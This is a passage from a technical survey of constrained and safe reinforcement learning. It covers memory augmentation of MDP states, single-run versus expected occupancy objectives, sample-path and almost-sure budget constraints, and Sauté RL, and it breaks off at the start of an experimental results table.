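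Solving the linear program also gives the policy that no stationary policy could match. Suppose again that each risky action earns 1 and that the chance of taking any risk must not exceed 0.19. Let $x$ be the probability of a risky first action, and let $y$ and $q$ be the entries for "0, risky" and "1, risky". The chance of any risk is $x+y$, the expected reward is $x+y+q$, and the flow equations imply $q\le x$. The reward is therefore at most $0.19+x\le0.38$, and the agent achieves 0.38 with $x=q=0.19$ and $y=0$. Normalising this solution gives the rule "take the first risk with probability 0.19, then repeat the first action". The agent does not have to store the result of its random first choice, because the cost so far already records it.

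For nonlinear functions of the total cost, Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a convenient version of the argument. They charge each step the amount by which it raises the function,

$$\tilde c(s,x,a)=f(x+c(s,a))-f(x),$$

where $x$ is the cost so far. Over a run these charges add up to $f(C)-f(0)$, because all intermediate terms cancel. If $f$ squares the total, a risky action costs 1 when it is the first and 3 when it is the second. The expected charges are 2 under A, 1.5 under B and 1 under C, the same expected squares as before.

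### How small the memory can be

Using the whole history as memory always works in principle, because the enlarged MDP is then a tree whose occupancy measure is the trajectory distribution. The important question is how small the memory can be. In the table, $k=|S||A|$ is the number of state-action pairs.

| Requirement concerns | Memory | Update | Memory values after $t$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
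| Whether a failure ever happens | One bit | Set to 1 on failure | 2 |
| Total cost | Running total | Add the latest cost | $t+1$ if costs are 0 or 1 |
| Worst single cost | Running maximum | Keep the larger value | Number of different costs |
| A temporal-logic property | State of an automaton | Automaton's transition rule | Number of automaton states |
| Visit frequencies in one run | A count for each pair | Add 1 to one count | $\binom{t+k-1}{k-1}$ |
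| Anything else | Whole history | Append the transition | $k^t$ |

*On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) adds the running maximum to the state because dynamic programming on the original states alone generally fails for that problem.

Tracking a summary instead of the full history can keep the state space much smaller. In the earlier ten-step problem, adding the running total raises the number of free entries from 10 to 55, while adding the full history raises it to 1,023. The running total is enough for any limit on the expected value of a function of total cost. With ten state-action pairs and twenty steps, there are $10^{20}$ histories but only about 10 million count vectors.

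Discounting can eliminate this saving. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) study objectives that depend on the discounted visit frequencies within one run, and they use the frequencies so far as memory. A visit at time $t$ adds $\gamma^t$ to the corresponding entry, so the entries record when each visit took place. Except at special values of $\gamma$, where different histories can produce the same memory value, each memory value corresponds to exactly one history.

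Two histories of the same length that end in the same state can share a memory value if the difference between their final values of $X$ is the same for every shared continuation. A charge at that point can then account for the difference. For total cost, the difference is the difference in past cost, so no memory is needed. For squared total cost, the difference depends on what comes later, so the agent needs the running total. For the probability that the total exceeds a budget $b$, all totals above $b$ can share one value. With costs of 0 or 1 and a whole-number budget, the memory needs only $b+2$ values, however long the run.

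Making an expectation linear in the occupancy measure can require adding more memory to the state than a good policy needs. Suppose an agent minimises $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$, a standard risk-averse objective with $\beta>0$. By the two-policy test, this objective is not a function of the occupancy measure. But past cost only multiplies the objective by a positive factor, so it does not change the best way to continue. As Santos and colleagues note, deterministic Markov policies are therefore enough for this objective.

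### What the memory costs

Adding memory multiplies the number of variables in the linear program by the number of memory values. Costs that are not whole numbers make this worse, because almost every history can have its own total. Carpin and colleagues warn of an "unmanageable number of decision variables" and round each cost down to a multiple of a grid step $\Delta$. After $H$ steps, the recorded total is too low by at most $H\Delta$, so setting $\Delta=\varepsilon/H$ keeps the error to at most $\varepsilon$. With 100 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and costs of at most 1, the time-indexed program has 20,000 variables. Keeping the error below 0.5 takes about 5,000 grid values, which raises the number of variables to about 100 million.

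If the agent rounds costs down, the recorded total can stay within the safety budget even when the true total exceeds it. Rounding up avoids this but can make a feasible problem look infeasible.

In theory the grid is unnecessary. Laroche and colleagues prove that a memoryless policy can match the occupancy measure of any other policy even when the state space is infinite, provided that the measure meets a technical limit on its size. Discounting guarantees that it does. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses the same result for a class of state spaces that includes real-valued totals. But the linear program then has infinitely many variables, so solving it on a computer requires a grid or some other approximation.

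Each budget needs its own running total, and each added total multiplies the number of possible memory states. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) describes an earlier method that tracks all remaining budgets and whose computation grows exponentially with the number of constraints. When the memory is too large for a linear program, an agent can instead plan just from its current situation. Santos and colleagues do this with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

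The deployed agent must also observe its own costs to keep its memory correct. Suppose an agent following policy C fails to detect the cost of a risky first action 10% of the time. Its memory then records a safe action, so it takes a second risk. This error raises the chance of two risks from zero to 5%. A stationary policy keeps no such record, so this error cannot affect it.

### What the agent still has to learn

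Although the enlarged MDP may have thousands of times as many states, it has no new unknown probabilities. The designer chose the memory's update rule, so the agent only has to learn $P(s'\mid s,a)$. It can pool data from all its visits to a state-action pair, whatever the memory was at the time.

Suppose that each step's cost is between 0 and 1 and that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of total cost. Chávez and Li show that, up to logarithmic factors, $|S||A|H^4L^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples from a simulator are then enough to find a policy whose expected $f(C)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The number of grid values appears only inside a logarithm. However, a hard threshold such as "the total exceeds $b$" jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite $L$ exists if costs are continuous. If all costs are 0 or 1, a ramp one unit wide can replace the jump and keep the same values at whole numbers.

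To pool experience across memory values, the agent must know the cost of each transition and learn a model of the transitions. If costs were random, it would also have to learn to predict the memory's next value. A model-free algorithm estimates the value of each enlarged state directly, so it has less data for each memory value unless it reuses every transition for all memory values.

### Memory for ordinary expected costs

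An expected-cost limit needs no memory, because some memoryless policy is always at least as good. Memory can still make such a policy's performance easier to reach. Yu, Bae and Lee use it for a constraint on long-run average cost. Their memory $z$ is the total violation so far, with slack counted as negative. They change the reward for a step that takes the memory from $z$ to $z'$ to

$$\tilde r=r+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

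where $\Phi$ is zero for $z\le0$, then grows quadratically and finally linearly. Over a run, the new rewards add up to the original reward minus $\Phi$ of the final violation.

The slope of $\Phi$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier. It is zero while the agent is within its limit and rises as violations accumulate. Each time an algorithm adjusts a multiplier, it changes the reward function, so its earlier value estimates are out of date. Here only the memory changes, while the reward function on the enlarged states stays the same.

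After $T$ steps, both the regret (the reward lost compared with the best stationary policy) and the total violation are of order $\sqrt T$ with high probability, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. No algorithm can improve on this rate for both at once. The best earlier guarantee for an efficient algorithm under the same assumptions was of order $T^{2/3}$. These assumptions allow some states that every policy eventually leaves for good, but the agent must be able to travel between any two of the remaining states. The algorithm must also be given in advance how much slack some policy achieves and how much values differ between states.

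The memory grid has a spacing of $1/\sqrt T$, so rounding adds an error of at most $\sqrt T/2$ over the whole run, which does not worsen the rate. The grid has up to $4T^{3/2}+1$ values, and the algorithm takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|T^{5/2}$ arithmetic operations, which is polynomial but still large. For the 32,000 steps in the paper's experiments, the grid could have up to about 23 million values.

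Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, argue that adding the remaining safety budget to the state is "often crucial" even for limits on average cost, and that the optimal policy must depend on it. They had earlier used the same memory in Sauté RL for limits that must hold in every run. In their illustration, a robot can take two paths through a hazardous area. Both paths are within the budget, but they cross, and a robot that switches paths at the crossing can exceed it, so the robot needs to know how it got there.

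This argument holds for a limit on the cost of each run but not for a limit on the average cost. Suppose the first path has a cost of 2 before the crossing and 0 after it, the second has a cost of 0 before and 2 after, and the limit is 2. If a robot picks a path by coin toss and stays on it, every run has a total cost of 2. If it tosses a new coin at the crossing, the total is 4 in a quarter of its runs, 0 in another quarter and 2 in the rest. The average is still 2, so the robot meets the expected-cost limit without memory.

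The experiments are more favourable to memory. On a pendulum swing-up task, Sootla and colleagues compared a standard Lagrangian algorithm with and without the remaining budget in the state, using the same default settings. With the budget, the average cost almost never exceeded the limit during training, while the plain version had trouble converging. Adding the budget to a stronger algorithm also made training steadier on a navigation task. They suggest that the budget helps because costs are rare and an agent without it learns of a violation only after the episode. They used only three random seeds per setting and acknowledge that tuning would improve the plain algorithm, so the evidence is limited.

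These results are compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that a good memoryless policy exists but not that an algorithm will find it. The policy may also have to depend on time. Sootla and colleagues study episodes of finite length and allow different discount factors for reward and cost, but the policies in their basic formulation depend only on the state. In such problems, the remaining budget can give the policy some information about the time.

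*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a policy that exists but is hard to find. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can return or stay. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 is optimal and gives exactly a third of the time in each place. But as with the machine's multiplier of 3, no fixed weighting of the three places makes this the only optimal policy. If the weights are equal, every policy is optimal, and if they differ, the robot spends too little time in at least one region.

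Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore add the multipliers to the state and train a policy that can respond to any multiplier values. After deployment, the multiplier for a region rises when the robot has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough. If a strictly feasible policy exists and some technical conditions hold, the robot meets its constraints in the long run with probability one, and its average reward is close to optimal, with a gap proportional to the step size of the updates. The multipliers never settle on values that produce a good fixed policy, so the robot must keep updating them as long as it operates. They are a running record of past shortfalls, much like the total violation that Yu, Bae and Lee track.

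## Limits on visit frequencies within a single trajectory

The robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions can meet this requirement by moving back and forth between them. If it instead picks one region by coin toss and stays there forever, it spends half its time in each region on average over many runs, but in every run it spends no time in one of them.

Let $\hat d$ be the visit frequencies in one run, so that the occupancy measure is their average, $d^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\hat d\,]$. For a convex cost function $f$, such as the distance from an expert's frequencies, we can average over runs either before or after applying $f$. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the gap:

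$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat d\,]\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat d\,)\big].$$

If $f$ is linear, the two sides are equal, so the order does not matter for expected costs. Otherwise, the left side, which Zahavy and colleagues use in their convex problems, can make single runs look safer than they are.

For policies A (repeat), B (toss again) and C (do the opposite), let $x$ be the share of risky steps in a run and let $f(x)=(x-\tfrac12)^2$. The expected share is 1/2 under all three, so $f(\mathbb{E}[x])=0$. Under A, $x$ is always 0 or 1, so $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]=1/4$. Under B, half of the runs have exactly one risky step and therefore $f(x)=0$, which halves the average to 1/8. Under C, every run has exactly one risky step, so the average is 0. By the two-policy test, the single-run cost $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$ is not a function of the occupancy measure.

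Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, credit Derman with first pointing out the difference, in 1970. The expected frequencies are enough if only the total load from thousands of runs matters, but the single-run version is more appropriate for a trading strategy or a self-driving car, which has to do well in the run that actually happens. The single-run version can also mislead. Suppose an agent imitates an expert who follows policy A, and $f$ measures the distance from the expert's average frequencies. An exact copy of the expert then has a cost of 1/4, while C has a cost of 0 even though none of its runs looks like one of the expert's.

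### One run, n runs and infinitely many

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a formulation that covers both versions, and they extended it in *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (2023). Let $\hat d_n$ be the visit frequencies pooled over $n$ runs of $H$ steps each. Written for costs, the objectives are

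$$F_1(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[f(\hat d_1)],\qquad F_n(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[f(\hat d_n)],\qquad F_\infty(\pi)=f(d^{\pi}).$$

For independent runs and continuous $f$, $F_n$ approaches $F_\infty$ as $n$ grows. With the quadratic cost above, policy A has $F_n=1/(4n)$. Santos and colleagues show that a gap of order $1/n$ is unavoidable if $f$ is strongly convex (curved everywhere by at least some constant $c>0$):

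$$F_n(\pi)-F_\infty(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{c}{2n}\sum_{s,a}\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat d_1(s,a)\big].$$

If $f$ has a kink, the gap can shrink more slowly. For $f(x)=|x-\tfrac12|$, it is about $0.4/\sqrt n$ under A. Penalties for exceeding a limit usually have such a kink.

How much does a designer lose by optimising $F_\infty$ when only $n$ runs will take place? If $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of total absolute change in the frequencies, Mutti and colleagues bound the loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

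$$4LH\sqrt{\frac{2|S|\log(4H/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The loss can never exceed $2L$, because two frequency distributions differ by at most 2 in total. With three states, six steps and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is below $2L$ only for more than 5,300 runs, so it gives no useful limit for a single run. The factor $H$ is also unnecessary. By Jensen's inequality, the loss is at most the gap $F_n-F_\infty$ of the policy that minimises $F_\infty$, and the variance of an average limits this gap to $L\sqrt{|S|/n}$.

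Experiments by Mutti and colleagues are better evidence that the loss is real. In environments with two or three states, they compared the best policy for a single run with the best policy for infinitely many runs, using 1,000 runs of each. In a six-step exploration task, the single-run policy always visits each of three states exactly twice, which gives the maximum entropy of $\log 3\approx1.10$. The infinite-run policy randomises in all three states and sometimes visits them unevenly. In a 12-step imitation task, the expert spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The single-run policy matches this exactly in every run, with four and eight steps, while the infinite-run policy sometimes misses. The single-run policy also did significantly better in a five-step investment task. They chose these environments for their simplicity, so the results do not show how large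 the loss is in realistic problems.

In linearly constrained problems, the number of runs makes no difference if the constraints limit expected visit frequencies, but it can matter if each run has to stay within the limit. Suppose at most half of the steps may be risky. Policies A, B and C all comply on average, but C complies in every run, B in three quarters of its runs and A in only half.

### Why a single run calls for memory

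Suppose the first of two steps is risky with probability 1/2, and the agent controls only the second. An agent that remembers the first step can do the opposite on the second and achieve a single-run cost of 0. An agent without memory will match the first step in half of all runs, whatever it does, so its cost is 1/8.

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, proved that when the objective is the entropy of state visits in a single run, some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal, while Markov policies can be worse. The 2023 paper extends this result to other functions. The proof treats each full history as a state, which gives an ordinary MDP with a deterministic optimal policy.

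The Markov policies' loss comes from not knowing what has already happened. Mutti and colleagues attribute it to randomness, arguing that the best Markov policy generally has to randomise to make up for its missing memory. This can be true for stationary policies: in the original two-step example, B is the best stationary policy, and both deterministic ones have a cost of 1/4. But a Markov policy can also use the time, so it never has to randomise. Each trajectory passes through a given state at a given time at most once, so $F_1$ is linear in the action probabilities there, and some deterministic choice is at least as good as any mixture. Where chance decides the first step, for example, "always safe" has the same cost of 1/8 as a coin toss.

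Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that the same ranking of policies holds with discounting. In their example, a run starts at random in one of two states. The agent then returns to a hub at every other step and chooses which of the two states to visit next. The cost is lowest if the agent visits both equally. Alternating between them on a fixed schedule does better than any stationary policy, and a policy that remembers where the run started does better than any fixed schedule.

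With several runs, it also matters whether the agent can use information from the other runs. If runs follow one another and the agent remembers them, they amount to one long run of $nH$ steps. If they are simultaneous and there is no communication between them, randomising can help. Suppose an agent must choose one of two rooms for a whole run, and the pooled share of time in each room should be 1/2. All copies of a deterministic policy choose the same room, so the squared error is 1/4. Tossing a coin in each run reduces the expected squared error to $1/(4n)$.

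### Where the computational difficulty lies

Finding the best single-run policy is NP-hard. Mutti and colleagues prove this through results on planning with partial observations. Santos and colleagues (2025) give a shorter proof based on the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target $k$. The agent passes through one state per number and chooses whether to include that number. The cost is the squared difference between the chosen sum and $k$, with weights that cancel the discounting. The agent can achieve zero cost if and only if some subset adds up to $k$. This cost function is smooth and convex, so the single-run problem is hard even for convex costs, which are easy to minimize when they depend on expected frequencies.

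However, these problems are hard only when the numbers are very large. With $N$ numbers no larger than $M$, the running total has at most $NM+1$ values, so dynamic programming on it solves the problem. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) proves that the running total is also enough for objectives that distort probabilities the way people tend to, although the best policy may have to randomise.

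If $f$ depends on all the frequencies and there is no discounting, a policy can track visit counts instead of the complete history. Mutti and colleagues compute their single-run policies on an MDP whose states are complete histories. In their exploration task, there are up to 729 sequences of six states but only 28 possible count vectors. For a fixed number of states and actions, the number of count vectors grows polynomially with the length of the run.

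Learning is less of an obstacle than planning. Mutti and colleagues obtain regret of order $H^2|S|\sqrt{|A|K}$ over $K$ episodes, assuming that $f$ is known and that a planner solves the single-run problem exactly. The best possible order for ordinary rewards is $\sqrt{H|S||A|K}$, which has the same dependence on $K$.

### Carrying the running occupancy

To make the discounted single-run problem an ordinary MDP, Santos and colleagues (2025) add the visit frequencies so far to the state. This is a case of the general augmentation theorem. The memory $o_t$ has one entry per state-action pair, starts at zero and changes by

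$$o_{t+1}(s,a)=o_t(s,a)+\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{S_t=s,\,A_t=a\}.$$

The loss is zero until step $H$, when it is $f\big(\tfrac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^H}\,o_H\big)$. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in this enlarged MDP is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best history-dependent policy for the $H$-step problem. Cutting off an infinite run at $H$ adds at most $8L\gamma^H$ to the loss, which is about $0.0002L$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=100$.

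The running occupancy is easy to update, but discounting again gives almost every history its own memory value, so the enlarged MDP has about as many states as histories. Santos and colleagues therefore plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which finds the optimal action as the number of simulations grows to infinity but needs a simulator of the environment.

In the experiments, the agent ran 4,000 search iterations before each action, with $\gamma=0.9$. The table gives the mean single-run cost over ten runs. "Stationary" is the best policy for infinitely many runs.

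| Task and environment | Random | Stationary | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
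| Imitation, mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Largest of three costs, small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

Tree search beat the stationary policy on every task except Taxi imitation, where they tied. The task in the last row is closest to a safety requirement, since the agent has to keep three different costs low in the same run. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from memory, because the stationary policy also ignores the time step, and using the time step alone can improve results.

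### When the gap closes

Chance fluctuations can average out within a single longer run. Suppose A repeats its first action forever, B tosses a new coin at every step, and C chooses its first action at random and then alternates. Their single-run costs are as follows.

| | 2 steps | 100 steps | Discounted, $\gamma=0.9$ | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/8 | 1/400 | 0.013 | 0 |
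| C | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0 |

Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference between one run and infinitely many disappears over an infinite horizon. Santos and colleagues (2024) prove this for long-run averages when the MDP is unichain, the policy is stationary and $f$ is continuous and bounded. The process then settles into a single recurrent class, so the visit frequencies in almost every run converge to the same values. The restriction to stationary policies matters, because A keeps its gap of 1/4 even though the example has only one state and is therefore unichain.

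Discounting leaves a gap between the cost of a single run and the cost computed from expected frequencies, because the first few steps always keep a large share of the weight. With several recurrent classes, the gap remains even for long-run averages. Suppose each run eventually stays in one of two states, each with probability 1/2, and the cost is the sum of the squared long-run frequencies. Every run then has a cost of 1, while the expected frequencies give a cost of 1/2.

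Santos and colleagues added a little noise to their test environments so that the agent could always move from any state to any other. This removed the gap for long-run averages but not with discounting. Even without discounting, convergence can be slow. If the agent leaves its current state with probability 0.001 per step, about 90% of 100-step runs never leave their starting state.

### Limits on the long-run average of every run

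A sample-path constraint requires a run's long-run average cost to stay within a limit with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, compared it with the usual limit on the expected average. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between a risky room, with reward 1 and cost 1 per step, and a safe room with neither, and the limit is 1/2. The expected-average constraint lets the agent enter the risky room with probability 1/2, for an expected average reward of 1/2, although half of its runs then have twice the permitted cost. To satisfy the sample-path constraint, it must always choose the safe room and earn nothing. If the agent can move freely between the rooms, it can spend half of its time in each, and both constraints allow an average reward of 1/2.

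Sample-path constraints are stricter than constraints on expected averages, but they are easier to handle in one respect, because a near-optimal stationary policy exists whenever some policy meets the constraint. With expected averages, even a near-optimal stationary policy may not exist. Ross and Varadarajan proved the sample-path result first for MDPs in which the agent can travel between any two states and then, in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), for all finite MDPs.

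Individual runs can also differ widely under a policy that matches the target frequencies in expectation. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* constructs a policy for any achievable target by following one stationary policy and switching to another at a random time. In the earlier two-state example, where the target is half the time in each state with no moves between them, such a policy must eventually stay in one state, so each run spends almost all its time there.

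Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, also found that limits on expected frequencies can make the only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of an optimal plan should still be optimal from any later state. For example, suppose an agent is sent with equal probability to one of two rooms, where it stays forever. One room has no costs, the other lets the agent take risks, and the expected cost may be at most 1/2. The best plan is to take a risk at every step in the second room, because the harmless runs offset the dangerous ones. But once the agent is in that room, the plan has twice the permitted cost. Sample-path constraints avoid this problem because each run has to meet the limit by itself.

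One proposed fix for limits on expected visit frequencies is to change the limit as the agent reaches new states. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) calls this unsatisfactory for safety, because guarantees should not change with earlier outcomes. A sample-path constraint keeps the limit fixed but restricts only the long-run average, so a run can exceed the limit for its first million steps and still comply.

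## Constraints that must hold on every trajectory

Some limits, such as the size of a fuel tank, must hold in every run, and often at every moment of the run. If a car runs out of fuel on its first trip, low average consumption on later trips doesn't help. The occupancy measure determines whether an agent can ever enter an unsafe state, but not whether its total cost can exceed a budget. A linear program can find the best policy that avoids unsafe states, but finding the best policy that never exceeds a budget is NP-hard.

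### Never entering an unsafe state

Wachi and colleagues write state avoidance as a limit on the expected number of visits to a set $U$ of unsafe states. If the limit is zero, the constraint is

$$\sum_{s\in U}\sum_a d(s,a)=0.$$

Requiring safety on every trajectory is the joint chance constraint with $\delta=0$ from the earlier table. It guarantees safety with probability one and is still linear in the occupancy measure.

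The zero limit causes problems for methods that use Lagrange multipliers. No policy can visit $U$ fewer than zero times, so no policy has slack and the Slater condition fails. The earlier bound on the multiplier, $(V^*-\bar V)/\zeta$, now has a zero denominator. A finite multiplier still exists for the linear program, but it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that the machine from the first example must never break and that each fast step breaks it with probability $p$. Fast work then gives a higher penalized return until the multiplier reaches $2/p-1$, which is 3 for $p=1/2$ but 1,999 for $p=1/1000$. An algorithm that raises the multiplier after violations and lowers it when there is slack will never lower it.

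If the policy cannot distinguish all the states, there may be no finite penalty that enforces the constraint. Suppose an agent cannot tell two steps apart, so it must take a risky action with the same probability $p$ at each. It earns 1 each time it takes the action, and enters an unsafe state if it takes it twice. With a penalty of $\lambda\ge1$ for entering that state, it maximises $2p-\lambda p^2$ by choosing $p=1/\lambda$. The chance of entering the unsafe state is then $1/\lambda^2$, which is positive for every finite penalty.

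The designer can instead work out which actions leave the agent able to avoid $U$ with certainty, and remove all the others. This is simpler than using penalties, and it leaves an ordinary MDP without constraints.

### Budgets and refunds

A budget for the total cost is different, as the two-step example showed: of policies A, B and C, only C always stays within a budget of 1. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the version that applies at every moment:

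$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every }k\Big)=1.$$

If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so limiting it at every moment is equivalent to limiting it only at the end. The two limits can differ when some costs are negative, as when a car refuels. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a filling station, takes on 30 there and uses another 10 to reach its destination. Its final total would be 40 litres, which is within the 50-litre limit, but it would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

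A tank also cannot hold more than 50 litres, so the car should not be able to replace fuel it has not used. McMahan and Zhu cover this by requiring the running total to stay within an interval that can differ from step to step. A limit that applies only at the end is the special case in which the earlier intervals are too wide to restrict the total.

### What an agent loses without a record of its costs

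An agent that ignores past costs can lose an unlimited amount of expected reward, even with one state, two actions and two steps. In McMahan and Zhu's example, the first step costs either the whole budget $B$ or 0, each with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. At the second step, one action earns $x$ and costs $B$, while the other earns and costs nothing. An agent that has seen its first cost takes the reward when that cost was 0, for an expected reward of $x/2$. An agent that ignores the first cost must take the reward with probability 0, because it may already have spent the budget, so it earns nothing however large $x$ is. Remembering past states and actions does not help, because they do not reveal the random cost.

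*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a deterministic environment. Going left earns 1 and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A stationary policy that goes left with any positive probability can exceed the limit, so the only safe stationary policy goes right immediately and earns nothing.

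If only the expected damage has to stay within 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6. It also earns 5 on average, but the damage exceeds 5 in $(5/6)^6\approx33\%$ of runs. In simulations by Castellano and colleagues, the damage was always exactly 5 under the earlier policy but varied widely under this one. In other examples, the violation can be arbitrarily large. For instance, a gamble that causes damage of $100B$ with probability 1/100 has an expected damage of only $B$.

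The optimal value can also jump as the budget changes. Suppose the only way to earn $x$ is an action that costs exactly $B$. With a budget of $B$ the agent earns $x$, but with a slightly smaller budget it earns nothing. Under an expected-cost limit, it could still take the action with probability just below 1, so its expected reward would fall only slightly. When the limit applies to every run, a small error in measuring costs can therefore change the best plan completely.

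McMahan and Zhu conclude from such jumps that continuous techniques like linear programming fail. Linear programs over the original occupancy measure do fail, but those over the enlarged one work if the running total takes few enough values.

The agent never needs to randomise, which makes the problem easier in one respect. Given any random policy that stays within the budget, the agent can instead choose the best of the actions that policy might take at each step. Every resulting run was already possible under the random policy, so the budget still holds, and the expected reward is at least as high.

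### The smallest budget that guarantees safety

Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state. Damage at each step is either 0 or 1, so the remaining budget starts at a whole number $\Delta$ and falls by one with each unit of damage. Exceeding the budget means entering a failure state, so the requirement becomes avoiding failure states in the enlarged MDP.

The next step is to find the smallest budget $k_*(s,a)$ with which an agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of staying within its budget afterwards. It satisfies

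$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\Big[D(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $D$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers everything that can happen, however unlikely, and the minimum reflects the agent's freedom to choose its next action.

For example, suppose a robot can reach an exit by a detour or a shortcut. The detour always causes one unit of damage. The shortcut gets the robot to the exit without damage with probability 0.9. Otherwise the robot suffers one unit of damage and lands in a pit, and climbing out causes another. The minimal budget is 1 in the pit, 1 for the detour and 2 for the shortcut. A robot with a budget of 1 must therefore take the detour, even though the detour's expected damage is 1 and the shortcut's is only 0.2.

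The recursion has many solutions, because adding the same constant to every value of one solution gives another. Castellano and colleagues prove that starting from zero and repeatedly applying the right-hand side leads to the smallest solution, which is the minimal budget. In the robot example this takes two rounds. The value of the shortcut is 1 after the first round, which does not yet include the damage from climbing out, and 2 after the second.

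A policy that depends on the state and the remaining budget $k$ is safe if and only if it never takes an action with $k_*(s,a)>k$. With a budget of zero, this rule gives the permitted actions for state avoidance. With a larger budget, it removes states and actions from the search for a good policy.

The recursion depends on which transitions are possible but not on how likely they are. If every possible transition has probability at least $\mu$, then

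$$N\ge\frac1\mu\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

samples of each state-action pair reveal all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\delta=0.01$ and $\mu=0.001$, this is about 15,900 samples per pair. The number does not depend on how far ahead the agent plans or on how precise its value estimates have to be. However, someone has to know $\mu$ in advance, and rarer dangers take proportionally more data to find. The guarantee of safety with probability one holds only if the sample contains every dangerous transition.

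### Sauté RL

Real robots have continuous states and costs, so they cannot list their minimal budgets. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state in a form that works with standard deep reinforcement learning. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) If safety costs have a discount factor $\gamma$, the remaining budget $z$ follows

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=B.$$

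Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the budget in terms of current costs, so the update rule is the same at every step. With $B=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at each step keeps $z$ at 10, and its total discounted cost is exactly 10. If the cost is 1.1, $z$ falls faster and faster and eventually becomes negative. Costs are never negative here, so once $z$ is below zero it stays there.

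The agent minimises a task cost $g\ge0$, which Sootla and colleagues change to

$$\tilde g_n(s,z,a)=\begin{cases}g(s,a)&\text{if }z\ge0,\\ n&\text{if }z<0.\end{cases}$$

Only the environment changes, so any standard algorithm can train the agent. With $n=\infty$, an optimal policy of finite cost stays within the budget with probability one and is optimal among policies that do so. With finite $n$, under mild continuity conditions, some optimal policy depends only on $s$ and $z$. The optimal cost rises towards that of the problem with $n=\infty$ as $n$ grows.

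These theorems do not guarantee that the optimal policy for a finite $n$ is safe. Suppose a gamble saves a task cost of 1 but exceeds the budget with probability $p$, and there are no other task costs. With a task discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of $n$ at every later step adds up to $99n$ after discounting, so the agent accepts the gamble if $p<1/(99n)$. For $n=200$, the value in the paper's double-pendulum experiments, this threshold is about 1 in 20,000. As with Lagrange multipliers, no single finite penalty is large enough for every problem.

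The experiments compare Sauté with three ways of adding constraints to TRPO, a standard deep learning algorithm: a Lagrange multiplier, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a limit on CVaR over the worst 1% of runs. In one task, a robot arm must avoid a region, with a safety budget of 10. In the other, a mobile robot must reach a goal next to an unsafe area, with a safety budget of 20. The table gives safety costs measured during training.

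| | Arm: mean | Arm: 99th percentile | Mobile robot: mean | Mobile robot: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
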